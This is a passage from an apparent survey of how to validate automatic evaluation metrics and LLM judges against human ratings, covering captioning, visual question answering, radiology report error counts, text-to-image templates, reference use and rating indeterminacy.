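The sample is even less informative about how lenient the judge is. The rater rejected 30 answers, and the judge accepted one of them, or 3%, with a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 17%. Only more wrong answers would have narrowed that interval. Both systems in the check also ran on the same underlying model, while the benchmark covers 13 methods and four models.

Correlations within subgroups can matter more than the pooled correlation. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks taken from real work sessions. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the results, reading text directly and viewing slides, spreadsheets and web pages as images. The researchers compared its scores with human scores on 48 pieces of work, half text and half visual. The Spearman correlation was 0.79 for text and −0.26 for visual work. The pooled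 correlation of 0.26 obscures how well the judge agreed with human scores on text and how poorly it did on visual work.

With 24 items in each group, approximate 95% intervals run from 0.56 to 0.91 for text and from −0.61 to 0.17 for visual work. The second interval includes zero, so the data don't show that the judge ranks visual work backwards. But the intervals are far apart, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Pooling also hides a difference in average scores. People gave the visual work 0.67 on average and the text 0.48, while the judge gave both about 0.5.

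Using a second judge model would not have revealed any of this, because two models can agree closely with each other without agreeing with people at all. On 1,428 pieces of visual work, scores from a judge based on GPT-5.4 correlated with Sonnet's at 0.87.

### Forms of the question

The simplest question is whether a prediction is acceptable. Raters can answer it quickly, and the result is easy to explain because it is the share of predictions they accept. But yes-or-no answers don't distinguish a near miss from nonsense, or rank two acceptable captions. They also test only part of a metric that gives graded scores. The *MemEye* judge scores answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the benchmark reports the averages. To compare the judge with the rater, *MemEye* counted scores of 0.5 and above as acceptances. The kappa of 0.94 therefore doesn't reflect errors such as giving 0.5 to an answer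 that deserved 0.75, although these would change the averages.

A graded scale, typically from 1 to 5, records these differences, but raters need to agree on what each number means, or one may give a 3 where another would give a 4. Oi and colleagues used five-point scales for specific qualities but not for overall quality, because they found it hard to define each level of overall quality and feared that this would bias the scores.

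Three experts rated each of the 1,200 texts separately for correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness, giving 18,000 ratings. Separate ratings show which of these qualities a metric's scores track. On questions about photographs, CIDEr's tau was −0.28 with correctness and −0.39 with completeness, so it tended to give less complete answers higher scores. This is probably because the references for these questions are very short, and a fuller answer shares a smaller part of its wording with them. On captions, CLIPScore had a tau of about 0.2 with correctness and completeness, and near zero with fluency.

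Rating outputs on separate criteria doesn't show how much each criterion should count. A correct but long-winded answer may be better or worse than a concise one with a small mistake, and the sum of five scores doesn't show which. Oi and colleagues therefore also asked their experts to choose the best of the three outputs for each item. On the photograph questions, CIDEr's choice matched the experts' 25% of the time, less than the third expected from picking at random. Their own judge-based metric, HarmonicEval, matched 76.4% of the time and two of its rivals 75.0%, a difference of only one question because the task had at most 100.

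When raters choose between two predictions, as they also did for CapArena, nobody has to define a scale, and the choice can reveal small differences. However, it does not show whether the preferred caption is good, since both may be wrong. Comparing two captions of the same photograph also does not test whether a metric's scores mean the same thing across photographs, which matters to anyone who wants to reject every caption below a fixed score.

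### Counting errors in radiology reports

For long texts, raters can instead count mistakes. This method is most developed in radiology, where several datasets have followed ReXVal. RadEvalExpert is the set of AI-written reports released with *RadEval*, RadPref comes from Baharoon and colleagues, and *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) describes RadEvalX. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from X-rays to CT scans with MetricEval-BodyCT.

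| Dataset | Reports | Raters | What the raters recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 real reports on other patients | Six radiologists | Number of significant and insignificant errors of each type |
| RadEvalX | 100 reports by one AI system | Two radiologists, who had to reach consensus | The same, with eight types of error |
| RadEvalExpert | 624 reports by three AI systems | Radiologists | Errors, each significant or insignificant |
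| RadPref | 100 pairs of reports | Three radiologists | Errors, and a rating from 1 to 5 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300 AI-written versions of 100 real CT reports, with up to seven planted errors each | Two of four radiologists for each report | Type, significance and line of every error, and a ranking |

If raters count each type of error instead of giving a single rating of overall quality, researchers can test which types a metric detects. Schwartz and colleagues took pairs of ReXVal reports on the same X-ray and measured how often each metric gave the better score to the report with fewer errors. RadFact, a judge model that checks each statement in one report against the other, did so in 76.9% of pairs when the errors were false findings, but in 55.8% when they were omissions, which is not significantly better than chance. GREEN did about equally well on both, at 71.4% for false findings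 and 68.5% for omissions.

Error counts also depend on length, because a longer report contains more statements that could be wrong. Across all the ReXVal reports, Schwartz and colleagues found a tau of 0.55 between the number of errors and the length of the report. A metric could therefore do well just by giving long reports lower scores. Comparing only reports on the same X-ray removes differences between easy and difficult patients, and can change the result. In *RadEval*, BLEU had no significant correlation with serious errors when all the reports were pooled, but it was among the best metrics when only reports on the same examination were compared.

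Radiologists agree fairly well on what counts as an error, but much less on which errors are clinically significant. For MetricEval-BodyCT, Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite real reports and plant up to seven errors in each, all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know what the model had planted logged 1,582 errors over 600 readings and called only 29% of them significant. When two radiologists counted errors in the same reports, the tau between their counts was 0.69 for all errors but 0.40 for significant ones.

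*ReEvalMed* (2025) criticizes ReXVal for giving only the final counts and not the radiologists' reasons for calling an error significant. Without those reasons, someone designing a metric can't learn what separates significant errors from insignificant ones. MetricEval-BodyCT partly meets this objection by identifying the line of the report that contains each error.

A plain count of errors also gives a missed collapsed lung the same weight as a wrongly described old scar. Baharoon and colleagues weighted the errors that CRIMSON found, giving a full point to anything urgent and nothing to harmless age-related changes. The weighted total correlated with the radiologists' counts of significant errors in ReXVal at a tau of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the unweighted total. Even a weighted total doesn't show whether a doctor would sign the report, which may be why RadPref also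 includes an overall rating.

### How much the form matters: the Gecko study

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, compared several forms of question on the same generated images. They wrote or collected about 2,000 prompts and had four text-to-image systems draw each one. Forty crowd workers then gave about 108,000 answers, which took 2,675 hours. Every image went through four procedures, which the researchers call templates:

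- **Scale:** "How consistent is the image with the prompt?", from 1 to 5.
- **Word by word:** the rater marks each word of the prompt as aligned with the image or not aligned. This took about 30 seconds longer per image than the scale.
- **Generated questions:** a program turns the prompt into short questions, such as whether there is a horse, and the rater answers them.
- **Side by side:** the rater sees images from two systems and chooses the one that fits the prompt better.

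All four templates let raters say they were unsure. The table gives the results for the half of the prompts that came from existing collections. The first three columns of figures are Spearman correlations with the human scores, and the last is the percentage of side-by-side choices that the metric got right.

| Metric | Word by word | Scale | Generated questions | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
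| Gecko (newer models) | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 72.2 |
| VQAScore | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 73.1 |
| Gecko (older models) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 62.1 |
| VNLI | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 54.4 |
| DSG | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 49.6 |
| TIFA | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 41.7 |
| PyramidCLIP | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 64.3 |
| CLIP | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 54.4 |

The three templates that score one image at a time rank the metrics almost identically, although correlations are higher with the scale. With the side-by-side template, TIFA drops to last place and PyramidCLIP rises from near the bottom to third. The other half of the prompts, which the researchers wrote to test specific skills, shows the same pattern, where TIFA and DSG do better than both CLIP metrics on single images and worse on pairs.

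Wiles and colleagues conclude that a good metric for one purpose may be a poor one for another. This is probably partly because of how the metrics compute their scores. TIFA and DSG score an image by counting correct answers to a few questions about it, so two images often get the same score. In one of the study's examples, DSG gave all four systems' images 0.25. Ties have little effect on a correlation over thousands of images, but they don't show which of two images is better. CLIP metrics give finely graded scores and rarely tie. Their scores may also run higher for some prompts than for others, whatever the image looks like. That would lower a correlation across prompts but wouldn't affect a comparison of two images from the same prompt. So the last column differs from the others in the metric's task as well as the raters' task.

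The template can also introduce errors into the human data. One prompt asked for a scene without cars, but the program generated a question asking whether there were cars, so images that got full marks word by word scored only about half with the generated questions. How often raters were unsure also varied with the template. On the prompts written to test skills, they marked "unsure" for 2% to 4% of ratings on the scale, compared with 30% to 33% of answers to the generated questions.

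Some prompts were hard to judge under any template. Raters had to know what a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, looks like, or decide what makes a sculpture "futuristic". When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed, 1,256 of about 2,000, results from different templates contradicted each other less often. But they warn that this may leave the easier prompts, and a metric tested only on those would look better than it is. For teams that can't use all four templates, they recommend one that scores single images and one that compares two.

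### What raters see, and who they are

A rater who sees the reference tends to answer a different question from one who sees only the image. The *MemEye* rater compared each answer with the reference, using the same criterion as the judge. This fairly tests whether the judge compares two texts as a person would, but if the reference is wrong, the rater and the judge will probably make the same mistake, which will count as agreement. The same problem affects radiology. Corbière and colleagues note that a statement missing from the reference may be a true finding that the first radiologist left out. Mañas and colleagues avoided this problem by showing raters the image and no references, but this meant relying on what each rater noticed.

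Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists look for errors in 100 AI-written reports and in the 100 human reports on the same X-rays. Most studies use the human report as the reference, so it counts as perfect by definition. In this study, the radiologists could judge the AI report to be better. RadRef, which needs no reference, agreed with the radiologists about which report was better in 63% of cases.

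Raters shouldn't see anything that suggests which verdict to expect. *MemEye* hid the names of the systems, the radiologists in the RadRef study didn't know any metric's scores, and those who read the CT reports didn't know which errors were planted. If raters know that a caption comes from a famous model, they may forgive its mistakes, and the test would penalize a metric that scores captions without regard to their source.

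Crowd workers are suitable when anyone could judge the prediction. Otherwise the raters need relevant knowledge, which isn't always professional knowledge. In Choi and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the questions depended on familiarity with Korean life. One photograph showed orange bags beside a country road, which AI models identified as safety markers or wasp traps. Korean drivers know that the bags hold sand for icy weather. A rater from elsewhere might well have accepted "safety markers".

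Even when the raters are experts, a study needs more than one. Schwartz and colleagues compared ten metrics with each of their two radiologists separately, to see whether the metrics could identify which AI-written reports had fewer omissions. Eight of the ten did significantly better than chance when measured against the first radiologist's counts, but none did when measured against the second's. A team with only one of these radiologists could have confidently reached either conclusion, depending on which one it hired.

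### Rating independently or approving a judge's score

In most of the studies so far, people rated the predictions directly, and their ratings were then compared with the metric's. Choi and colleagues instead had four people rate how appropriate an AI judge's marks were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge, GPT-5-Mini, had marked each response against a short checklist, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item along with a reason. The researchers report a Pearson correlation of 0.82 and conclude that the judge is well aligned with people.

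This design can inflate agreement in several ways. Raters who see a score and a plausible reason for it tend to start from that score and change it only if something is clearly wrong. If the judge missed a mistake, its explanation won't mention it, so the rater may miss it too. Also, more than one score is often reasonable. Suppose a response could fairly get either 0.5 or 1 on a checklist item, and raters who score it on their own choose each half the time. An independent rater would then match the judge in half of such cases, while a rater asked only whether the judge's score is appropriate would say yes every time.

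The correlation of 0.82 is also hard to interpret. A rating of how appropriate a score is doesn't directly measure how good the response was, so it can't replace correlating the judge's scores with the scores people would have given on their own.

Corbière and colleagues used both designs to test RadMatch, their metric for radiology reports. When radiologists counted significant errors independently, the tau between their counts and RadMatch's was 0.45. In a separate check, radiologists corrected RadMatch's own list of errors for 60 examinations, and the tau between the original and corrected counts was 0.71. The two checks used different reports, so the design may not explain the whole gap. But 0.71 is far above the 0.40 that two radiologists reached when they counted significant errors separately. Seeing RadMatch's list probably influenced the radiologists, because a metric is otherwise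 unlikely to agree with them so much better than they agree with each other.

Asking raters to approve a judge's decisions is still a good way to find out what it gets wrong. The radiologists accepted 98.5% of RadMatch's decisions about which findings in the two reports correspond. But they downgraded or removed 25 of the 100 errors it had called significant, and raised the severity in only ten cases overall. RadMatch evidently tends to exaggerate errors. Choi and colleagues' raters also complained that the judge gave marks for matching keywords and scored incomplete answers too highly. Researchers who want both kinds of evidence can collect independent scores first and show raters the judge's marks afterwards. The number of raters who then change their minds gives some idea of how much the judge's marks influence them.

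## Comparing with references when several answers are correct

A list of references comes from a few people, so it usually includes only some of the correct answers. Suppose one person in twenty would give a particular correct answer. The chance that it appears at least once among *k* references is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 5% for one reference, 40% for ten and about 95% for 60. VQA Accuracy is stricter because an answer must match four of the ten references to get full marks, and this answer would do so on only about one question in a thousand.

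### Why the error is uneven

If a metric missed the same share of every system's correct answers, all the scores would be too low but the ranking would still be right. Let *a* be the share of a system's answers that are correct, *c* the share of those correct answers that the metric accepts, and *e* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*e*

Exact matching keeps *e* close to zero, but *c* depends on how a system words its answers. A system that is right 80% of the time but often uses unusual words might have a *c* of 0.6 and score 48%. Another that is right only 70% of the time but words its answers much as the references do might have a *c* of 0.9 and score 63%, which ranks it above the more accurate system.

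In *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024) tested eight systems on cropped photographs of everyday objects, with questions such as "What's this?" They scored the answers by exact matching and by a looser rule called Contains, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the systems.

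| System | Exact matching | Contains |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna version) | 26.5 | 27.5 |
| X2-VLM (large version) | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| BLIP-2 (OPT version) | 0.5 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA | 0.0 | 45.1 |

LLaVA answers in full sentences, so it never exactly matches a reference of one or two words, and exact matching ranks it last of the eight systems. Contains ranks it first, but that ranking may also be wrong, because a longer answer has more chances to include the right word. A third rule, which compares embeddings, ranks InstructBLIP first and LLaVA fourth.

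Unusual wording has a similar effect. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) discuss a question about the number of plant species in the Amazon, with the reference "40,000". People considered "tens of thousands" half right, but its word-overlap score is zero because it shares no words with the reference. Among English answer pairs with no words in common, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.10 with human ratings of similarity. A network trained to compare meanings reached 0.56, close to the 0.61 for human raters.

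### More references for each question

A system shown a photograph of a Lakeland terrier might answer "a dog". That is a good answer to "What's this?" but a useless one to "What breed is this dog?" If the only reference is "Lakeland terrier", exact matching and Contains both reject the answer for both questions.

Suppose ten people answer "What's this?", and seven write "dog", two "terrier" and one "puppy". If a system answers "a dog", VQA Accuracy removes the article and gives it full marks. For "What breed is this dog?", hardly anyone would write "dog", so the metric would rightly reject the same answer. References that people write for a particular question show how much detail it needs. But "Lakeland terrier", the most informative answer to the first question, scores zero because nobody wrote it.

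The LAVE results offer some support for this remedy, since exact matching did worst where there was only one reference. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of references may not explain the whole gap. The remedy also requires people to answer every new question several times, and some of their answers will be wrong.

### Alternative answer sets

Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, tried to get extra references without asking people to write them. They worked mainly with GQA, a dataset in which a program generates one reference per question from a structured description of the image. In a sample of 600 questions, a synonym or a broader term would also have been correct for 9.1%, and another 7.0% had several correct answers for other reasons. For a further 6.7%, the reference itself was wrong, which adding similar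 words can't fix.

For each reference, the researchers collect candidate alternatives from WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases of relations between words, and from two sets of embeddings. Some candidates are wrong, such as "man" as an alternative to "woman". To remove these, the researchers replace the reference with each candidate in 50 sentences. An entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, scores each new sentence against the original. The researchers discard candidates with an average score below 0.5 and keep the six best of the rest as the alternative answer set. A prediction in the set receives its average score, and any other prediction receives zero.

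For the reference "batter", the set includes "batsman", "hitter" and "player". If the reference is "terrier", "dog" should pass the filter, because "the terrier is asleep" implies "the dog is asleep". The metric would then probably give "a dog" partial or nearly full credit. This is reasonable for "What's this?" but wrong for "What breed is this dog?", and the metric would give the same credit for both because each set depends on the reference word, not the question. The filter works in only one direction. If the reference is "dog", it should remove "terrier", since a dog need not be a terrier, even when the photograph shows one.

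Under this metric, the scores of two systems rose from about 60% to 64.5% on GQA, but by less than one point on VQAv2, which already has ten references. Luo and colleagues checked the sets by asking three people whether each alternative could replace the original word, and kept those that a majority approved. The overlap between the automatic and the approved sets was 80.5%. Since the annotators could only delete entries, they must have rejected roughly a fifth of them, and the check couldn't reveal missing alternatives. It also didn't test whether people who saw the images would agree with the metric's scores for actual predictions. The method's main advantage is that it takes little work, since one set can serve every question that has the same reference.

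### A follow-up question

Ging and colleagues deal with answers that are correct but too general by asking the system for more detail. One part of their benchmark uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 23 of them types of terrier. They crop each photograph to the labelled object and ask the system "What's this?" They then embed the answer and all the class names, and count the answer as correct if the right class name is the closest to it.

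If the answer is closer to another class than to the right one, the program searches the broader classes above the right one in WordNet for the one most similar to the answer. For "a dog", this should be "dog", so the follow-up question is "What type of dog is this?", and the program scores the new reply in the same way. If no broader class has a cosine similarity of at least 0.37 with the answer, the follow-up question is "What type of object is this?", which doesn't hint at the right class.

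When a system answers "a dog", this procedure asks a follow-up question rather than accepting the answer as final. That is fair if the purpose is to test knowledge of breeds, but "a dog" is already a complete answer for someone who only wants to know what is in the picture. The follow-up raised the eight systems' scores by 8 to 15 points, but it doesn't help a system that lacks the knowledge or misunderstands the question. For example, X2-VLM called a slip-on shoe a "shoe" and, when asked what type of shoe it was, replied "black".

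The method needs a class hierarchy and access to the system to ask it a second question, so it can't rescore saved answers. Comparing embeddings also produces odd mistakes. For a photograph of a trilobite, an extinct sea animal, the program accepted "a fossilized leaf" but rejected "fossil", which was closest to "digital watch", apparently because Fossil is also a brand of watch.

The researchers compared other metrics with human ratings in a separate study of 1,000 VQAv2 questions. They chose questions on which many of the ten people who originally answered had agreed, and kept only the most common answer as the reference. BLIP-2's answers averaged 1.6 words and LLaVA's averaged 12.6. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the reference, without seeing the image. The table gives Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of ranks, between each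 metric and these ratings.

| Metric | Both systems | BLIP-2 only | LLaVA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with ten worked examples | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Contains | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| METEOR | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Exact matching | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

METEOR did well on each system separately but much worse on the two together. Ging and colleagues attribute this to a bias related to answer length that has little effect when the answers are all short or all long. Testing one system at a time would not reveal this bias.

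The raters agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, compared with 0.62 in the LAVE study. But their task was easier, because the researchers had selected clear questions and told the raters to compare two texts. The researchers also gave every exact match the top rating automatically, so the study couldn't find exact matches that were wrong. The study shows that GPT-4 compares an answer with a reference much as people do, but not whether the reference covers all the correct answers. GPT-4 cost about $3.66 per 1,000 predictions, whereas Contains costs almost nothing.

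### Several answers by experts

Medical questions need longer answers, and doctors can give different advice that is equally sound. To test metrics on such answers, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected several references per question in *MORQA*. Two of their datasets contain patients' questions with photographs, one about wounds and the other about skin conditions. The wound test set has three doctors' answers to each of 93 questions. The skin test set has about nine answers to each of 100 questions, including replies from online forums and two new answers by dermatologists.

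Three AI systems also answered the questions. For the English versions, two doctors rated each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. They could consult the references and disagree with them. The researchers then varied the number of references they gave to two judge models. With no references, the judges relied on the question and the photographs. The table shows the average of three correlation coefficients with the doctors' overall ratings.

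| References | Skin, GPT-4o | Skin, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Wounds, GPT-4o | Wounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The first reference helped in every case, and by far the most on skin conditions. Additional references also helped on wounds, but not consistently on skin conditions, perhaps because the available answers varied so much. So which references a judge receives can matter more than how many. Even the best correlation is below 0.5, though these are older judge models.

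The researchers also treated one doctor's answer about a wound as a prediction and scored it against the other two doctors' answers. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the doctors' answers an average of 0.55 and its own answers 0.61. Human raters scored the doctors higher, at 0.98 against 0.86 for GPT-4o. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and the doctors' only two, and GPT-4o was scoring its own answers. But BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore also gave GPT-4o slightly higher scores than the doctors. Even with two or three expert references, these metrics undervalue sound answers that experts word differently.

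Alternatively, a judge could use MORQA's three-point scale and give "a dog" half marks on the question about the terrier's breed, as true but incomplete, instead of having to accept or reject it. However, expert time is expensive, which limits such datasets to a few hundred questions.

### When looser matching accepts wrong answers

A looser metric accepts more correct answers, but often more wrong ones too. Accepting wrong answers helps weak systems most, because they give more of them. If a metric accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 91%, and a system that is right half the time scores 55%.

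Embedding metrics tend to score opposites such as "left" and "right" as similar, and Mañas and colleagues note that they can do the same with "there is a dog" and "there is no dog". The Contains metric ignores everything in an answer except the words that match the reference. In one of Ging and colleagues' examples, the reference was "carrots", and LLaVA answered that the vegetables were carrots and green beans. Contains gave this full marks, while GPT-4 gave it 0.25 because the beans were wrong. Contains is also easy to exploit. Ging and colleagues found that answering every VQAv2 question with a list of the 20 most common training answers scores 59.9%, while LLaVA, which used the images, scored 55.7%.

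Judge models make a different mistake when they accept a true answer that is too general. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as a kind of sink, which is the same error as a metric accepting "a dog" as a breed. Both answers are true of the image but only repeat information already in the question.

Some current instructions make this error more likely. The judge in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) must accept a "subset or superset" of the reference, provided the difference doesn't materially change or contradict the core answer. If the reference is "Lakeland terrier", a judge could easily decide that "a dog" meets this condition, even if the question asked for the breed. A better instruction would tell the judge to check first whether the reply gives the information the question asks for.

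A judge can be too strict and too lenient on the same benchmark. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 70.8% of verdicts. The researchers examined a small sample of the disagreements. Where the judge was too strict, the cause was often a scoring guide that didn't cover all the correct ways to fulfil a request. Where it was too lenient, the system had usually failed to preserve the original image or video it was supposed to edit. Making the judge more or less strict overall would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

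### Whether a judge should see references

References give a judge information it might not know or be able to see. The MORQA results favour including them, and judges with references came first in the ranking of 33 caption metrics. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models which of two written responses people had preferred. Average accuracy rose from 73.7% without a reference to 79.1% with one written by GPT-4o. The weakest judge gained eight points, while the strongest gained almost nothing. An older prompt that included the reference but gave little guidance on how to use it reached only 74.0%.

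But a judge may also treat one good answer as the only good answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this with summaries of news articles, which can be good in many ways. A judge model had to find the sentences with errors. The researchers varied the judge's input and measured how often it wrongly flagged a correct sentence. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences it flagged and the share of correct ones it left alone. Guessing at random would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.5.

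| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| A reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and a reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary was correct, but adding it undid most of the benefit of including the article. Kumar and colleagues think the judge flagged true sentences because the reference didn't mention them, even though the article supported them. A judge given a photograph and one reference caption might likewise flag a true detail missing from the caption. This experiment used only text and one judge model, so that possibility would need a direct test.

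The same researchers found the opposite on questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with a relevant passage and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Adding the reference to the passage also helped. They conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many.

Other studies have given judges wrong references to see how far the reference determines the verdict. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), four judges checked the values that AI agents passed to software tools. On two benchmarks, replacing the correct value in the reference with a wrong one reduced acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points and raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. The judges rejected many values that they had accepted when they had no reference.

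*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that models used as judges often ignored a false reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether answers matched the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the researchers replaced the reference with an unrelated answer. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with what the judge had learned in training.

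These two findings are compatible if judges rely on a reference mostly when they have no strong belief of their own. A judge that can't see the image usually has no such belief. It can't check whether the dog is a Lakeland terrier, so it will probably follow the reference even when the reference is wrong. The judge in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a recent test of visual reasoning, doesn't see the image and is instructed to treat the reference as true if the two answers disagree. This stops the judge from substituting its own reading of the image, but any error in the references also makes the scores wrong. In Luo and colleagues' GQA sample, that would have affected about one question in fifteen.

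A checked reference is therefore worth including for a question such as "What breed is this dog?" For a caption or an open question, the judge needs to see the image, and the instruction should present any references as examples of good answers. Under one of MORQA's instructions, complete advice gets full marks if it is consistent with at least one reference. Even a correct reference can mislead a judge that has the source, so developers should run the judge with and without references on the same human-rated predictions and examine those where its verdict changes.

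## When more than one verdict is defensible

Better references don't help when people disagree about an answer. In the made-up ratings for the vegetable photograph, two people accepted "with knife" and three rejected it. A majority vote rejects the answer, and LAVE's rule gives it 0.5. Neither label shows why the raters disagreed, although the reason affects how a metric should treat the answer.

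Two of the raters may have been careless, perhaps not reading the question to the end. In that case the answer is wrong, and a metric that accepts it makes a mistake. Or the raters may have understood the question differently, since "How is the veggies being cut?" can be about the tool or the shape of the pieces. Or all five may have found both verdicts reasonable and picked one only because the form required it. Five other raters could then easily have split the other way, and a metric shouldn't lose points for either verdict.

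*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two features of a task that can make several verdicts correct. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little information to settle on one interpretation, as with the vegetables. It is vague if it doesn't make clear where the cutoff is. The LAVE raters who disagreed about calling a clock "white" could have agreed about everything in the photograph and still differed over how much white is enough.

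Researchers still often compare judge models with the majority verdict alone. In *InfoEdit* (2026), a benchmark for systems that edit infographics, two judge models' agreement with the human majority was 0.91 to 0.93. Five runs of one judge gave nearly the same figure. This is good evidence that the judge is consistent, but it can't show how many majorities were narrow, or why.

### Telling careless ratings from real differences

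One way to tell errors from defensible disagreement is to ask raters for their reasons and show them those reasons again later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, did this with natural language inference, a text task in which people decide whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and marked whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still approved of their own reason.

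The annotators rejected 221 of their own 1,933 reasons, or 11%, which left 129 of the items' 878 different labels with no support. Removing those labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so part of the disagreement had come from mistakes. But the items kept 1.5 labels on average, which means careful people still defended different answers.

It is sometimes hard to say what counts as a mistake. In one passage, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement to be judged was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction, then rejected their own reasoning in the second round, while two of the other three approved it. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only labels that the other annotators approved, alpha rose to 0.69. Some of that increase may come from removing sound minority views.

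The procedure is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item across both rounds.

A photograph might settle many such disputes, because it contains details that a text leaves out. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In the Eye of the Beholder* with 225 statements. The same five people judged each statement twice, first against a caption and later against the photograph that the caption described. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The task is close to checking whether a caption is true of an image.

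Disagreement fell for 63 statements when people saw the photograph, but rose for 85. The average change was too small to distinguish from zero. With photographs, the five raters were unanimous on 92 statements and split three to two on 46. These counts don't measure how often people disagree about ordinary captions, because the researchers chose statements whose labels were likely to change once people saw the image.

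The raters were rarely guessing. Their average confidence was 5.4 on photographs where all five agreed and still 4.8 where they split three to two. A person's label could also stay the same while the reason for it changed. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of reasons, each pair from one person judging both versions of a statement, and found this in 157 pairs.

A judge model's own uncertainty may not show which cases are contested. When the researchers tested 13 fairly small vision-language models, the median rank correlation between the models' uncertainty and human uncertainty was only 0.15 for the photographs. A developer who wants to find contested cases therefore needs several human ratings, at least when working with models of this size.

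### Forced choice and response sets

Asking raters for their reasons separates mistakes from considered verdicts, but a rater who has to pick one verdict may still have found the other reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a person or model may find several ratings of the same item reasonable.

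The researchers compare two ways of asking for a rating. In a forced choice, the rater must select exactly one option. In the alternative, the rater selects every option that seems reasonable, and these form a response set. With "accept" and "reject" as the options, the response set can be only "accept", only "reject", or both.

The study's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives an equation that connects the two:

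*O* = *F* × *θ*

Here *θ* (theta) lists the share of raters with each response set, and *O* lists the share who pick each option when they have to choose one. The matrix *F* contains the probability that a rater with a given response set picks a given option. For two options it looks like this, where *f* is the probability that someone who finds both verdicts reasonable picks "accept":

| | Only "accept" is reasonable | Only "reject" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
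|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "accept" | 1 | 0 | *f* |
| Picks "reject" | 0 | 1 | 1 − *f* |

Suppose 30% of raters find only "accept" reasonable, 40% find only "reject" reasonable, and 30% find both reasonable. The share who pick "accept" is 0.3 + 0.3*f*, where *f* is the fraction of raters in the last group who pick "accept". If everyone in that group rejects, *f* is 0, so 30% of raters accept and 70% reject. Now suppose a judge model, asked about the item many times, has the same 30/40/30 split but always accepts when both verdicts are reasonable. For the judge, *f* is 1, so it accepts 60% of the time and rejects 40%.

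The human majority says "reject" and the judge's most common verdict is "accept". A standard test would record a disagreement, even though people and the judge have identical views about which verdicts are reasonable and differ only in which one they pick when they have to choose. In this example, the majority verdict changes once *f* exceeds two thirds.

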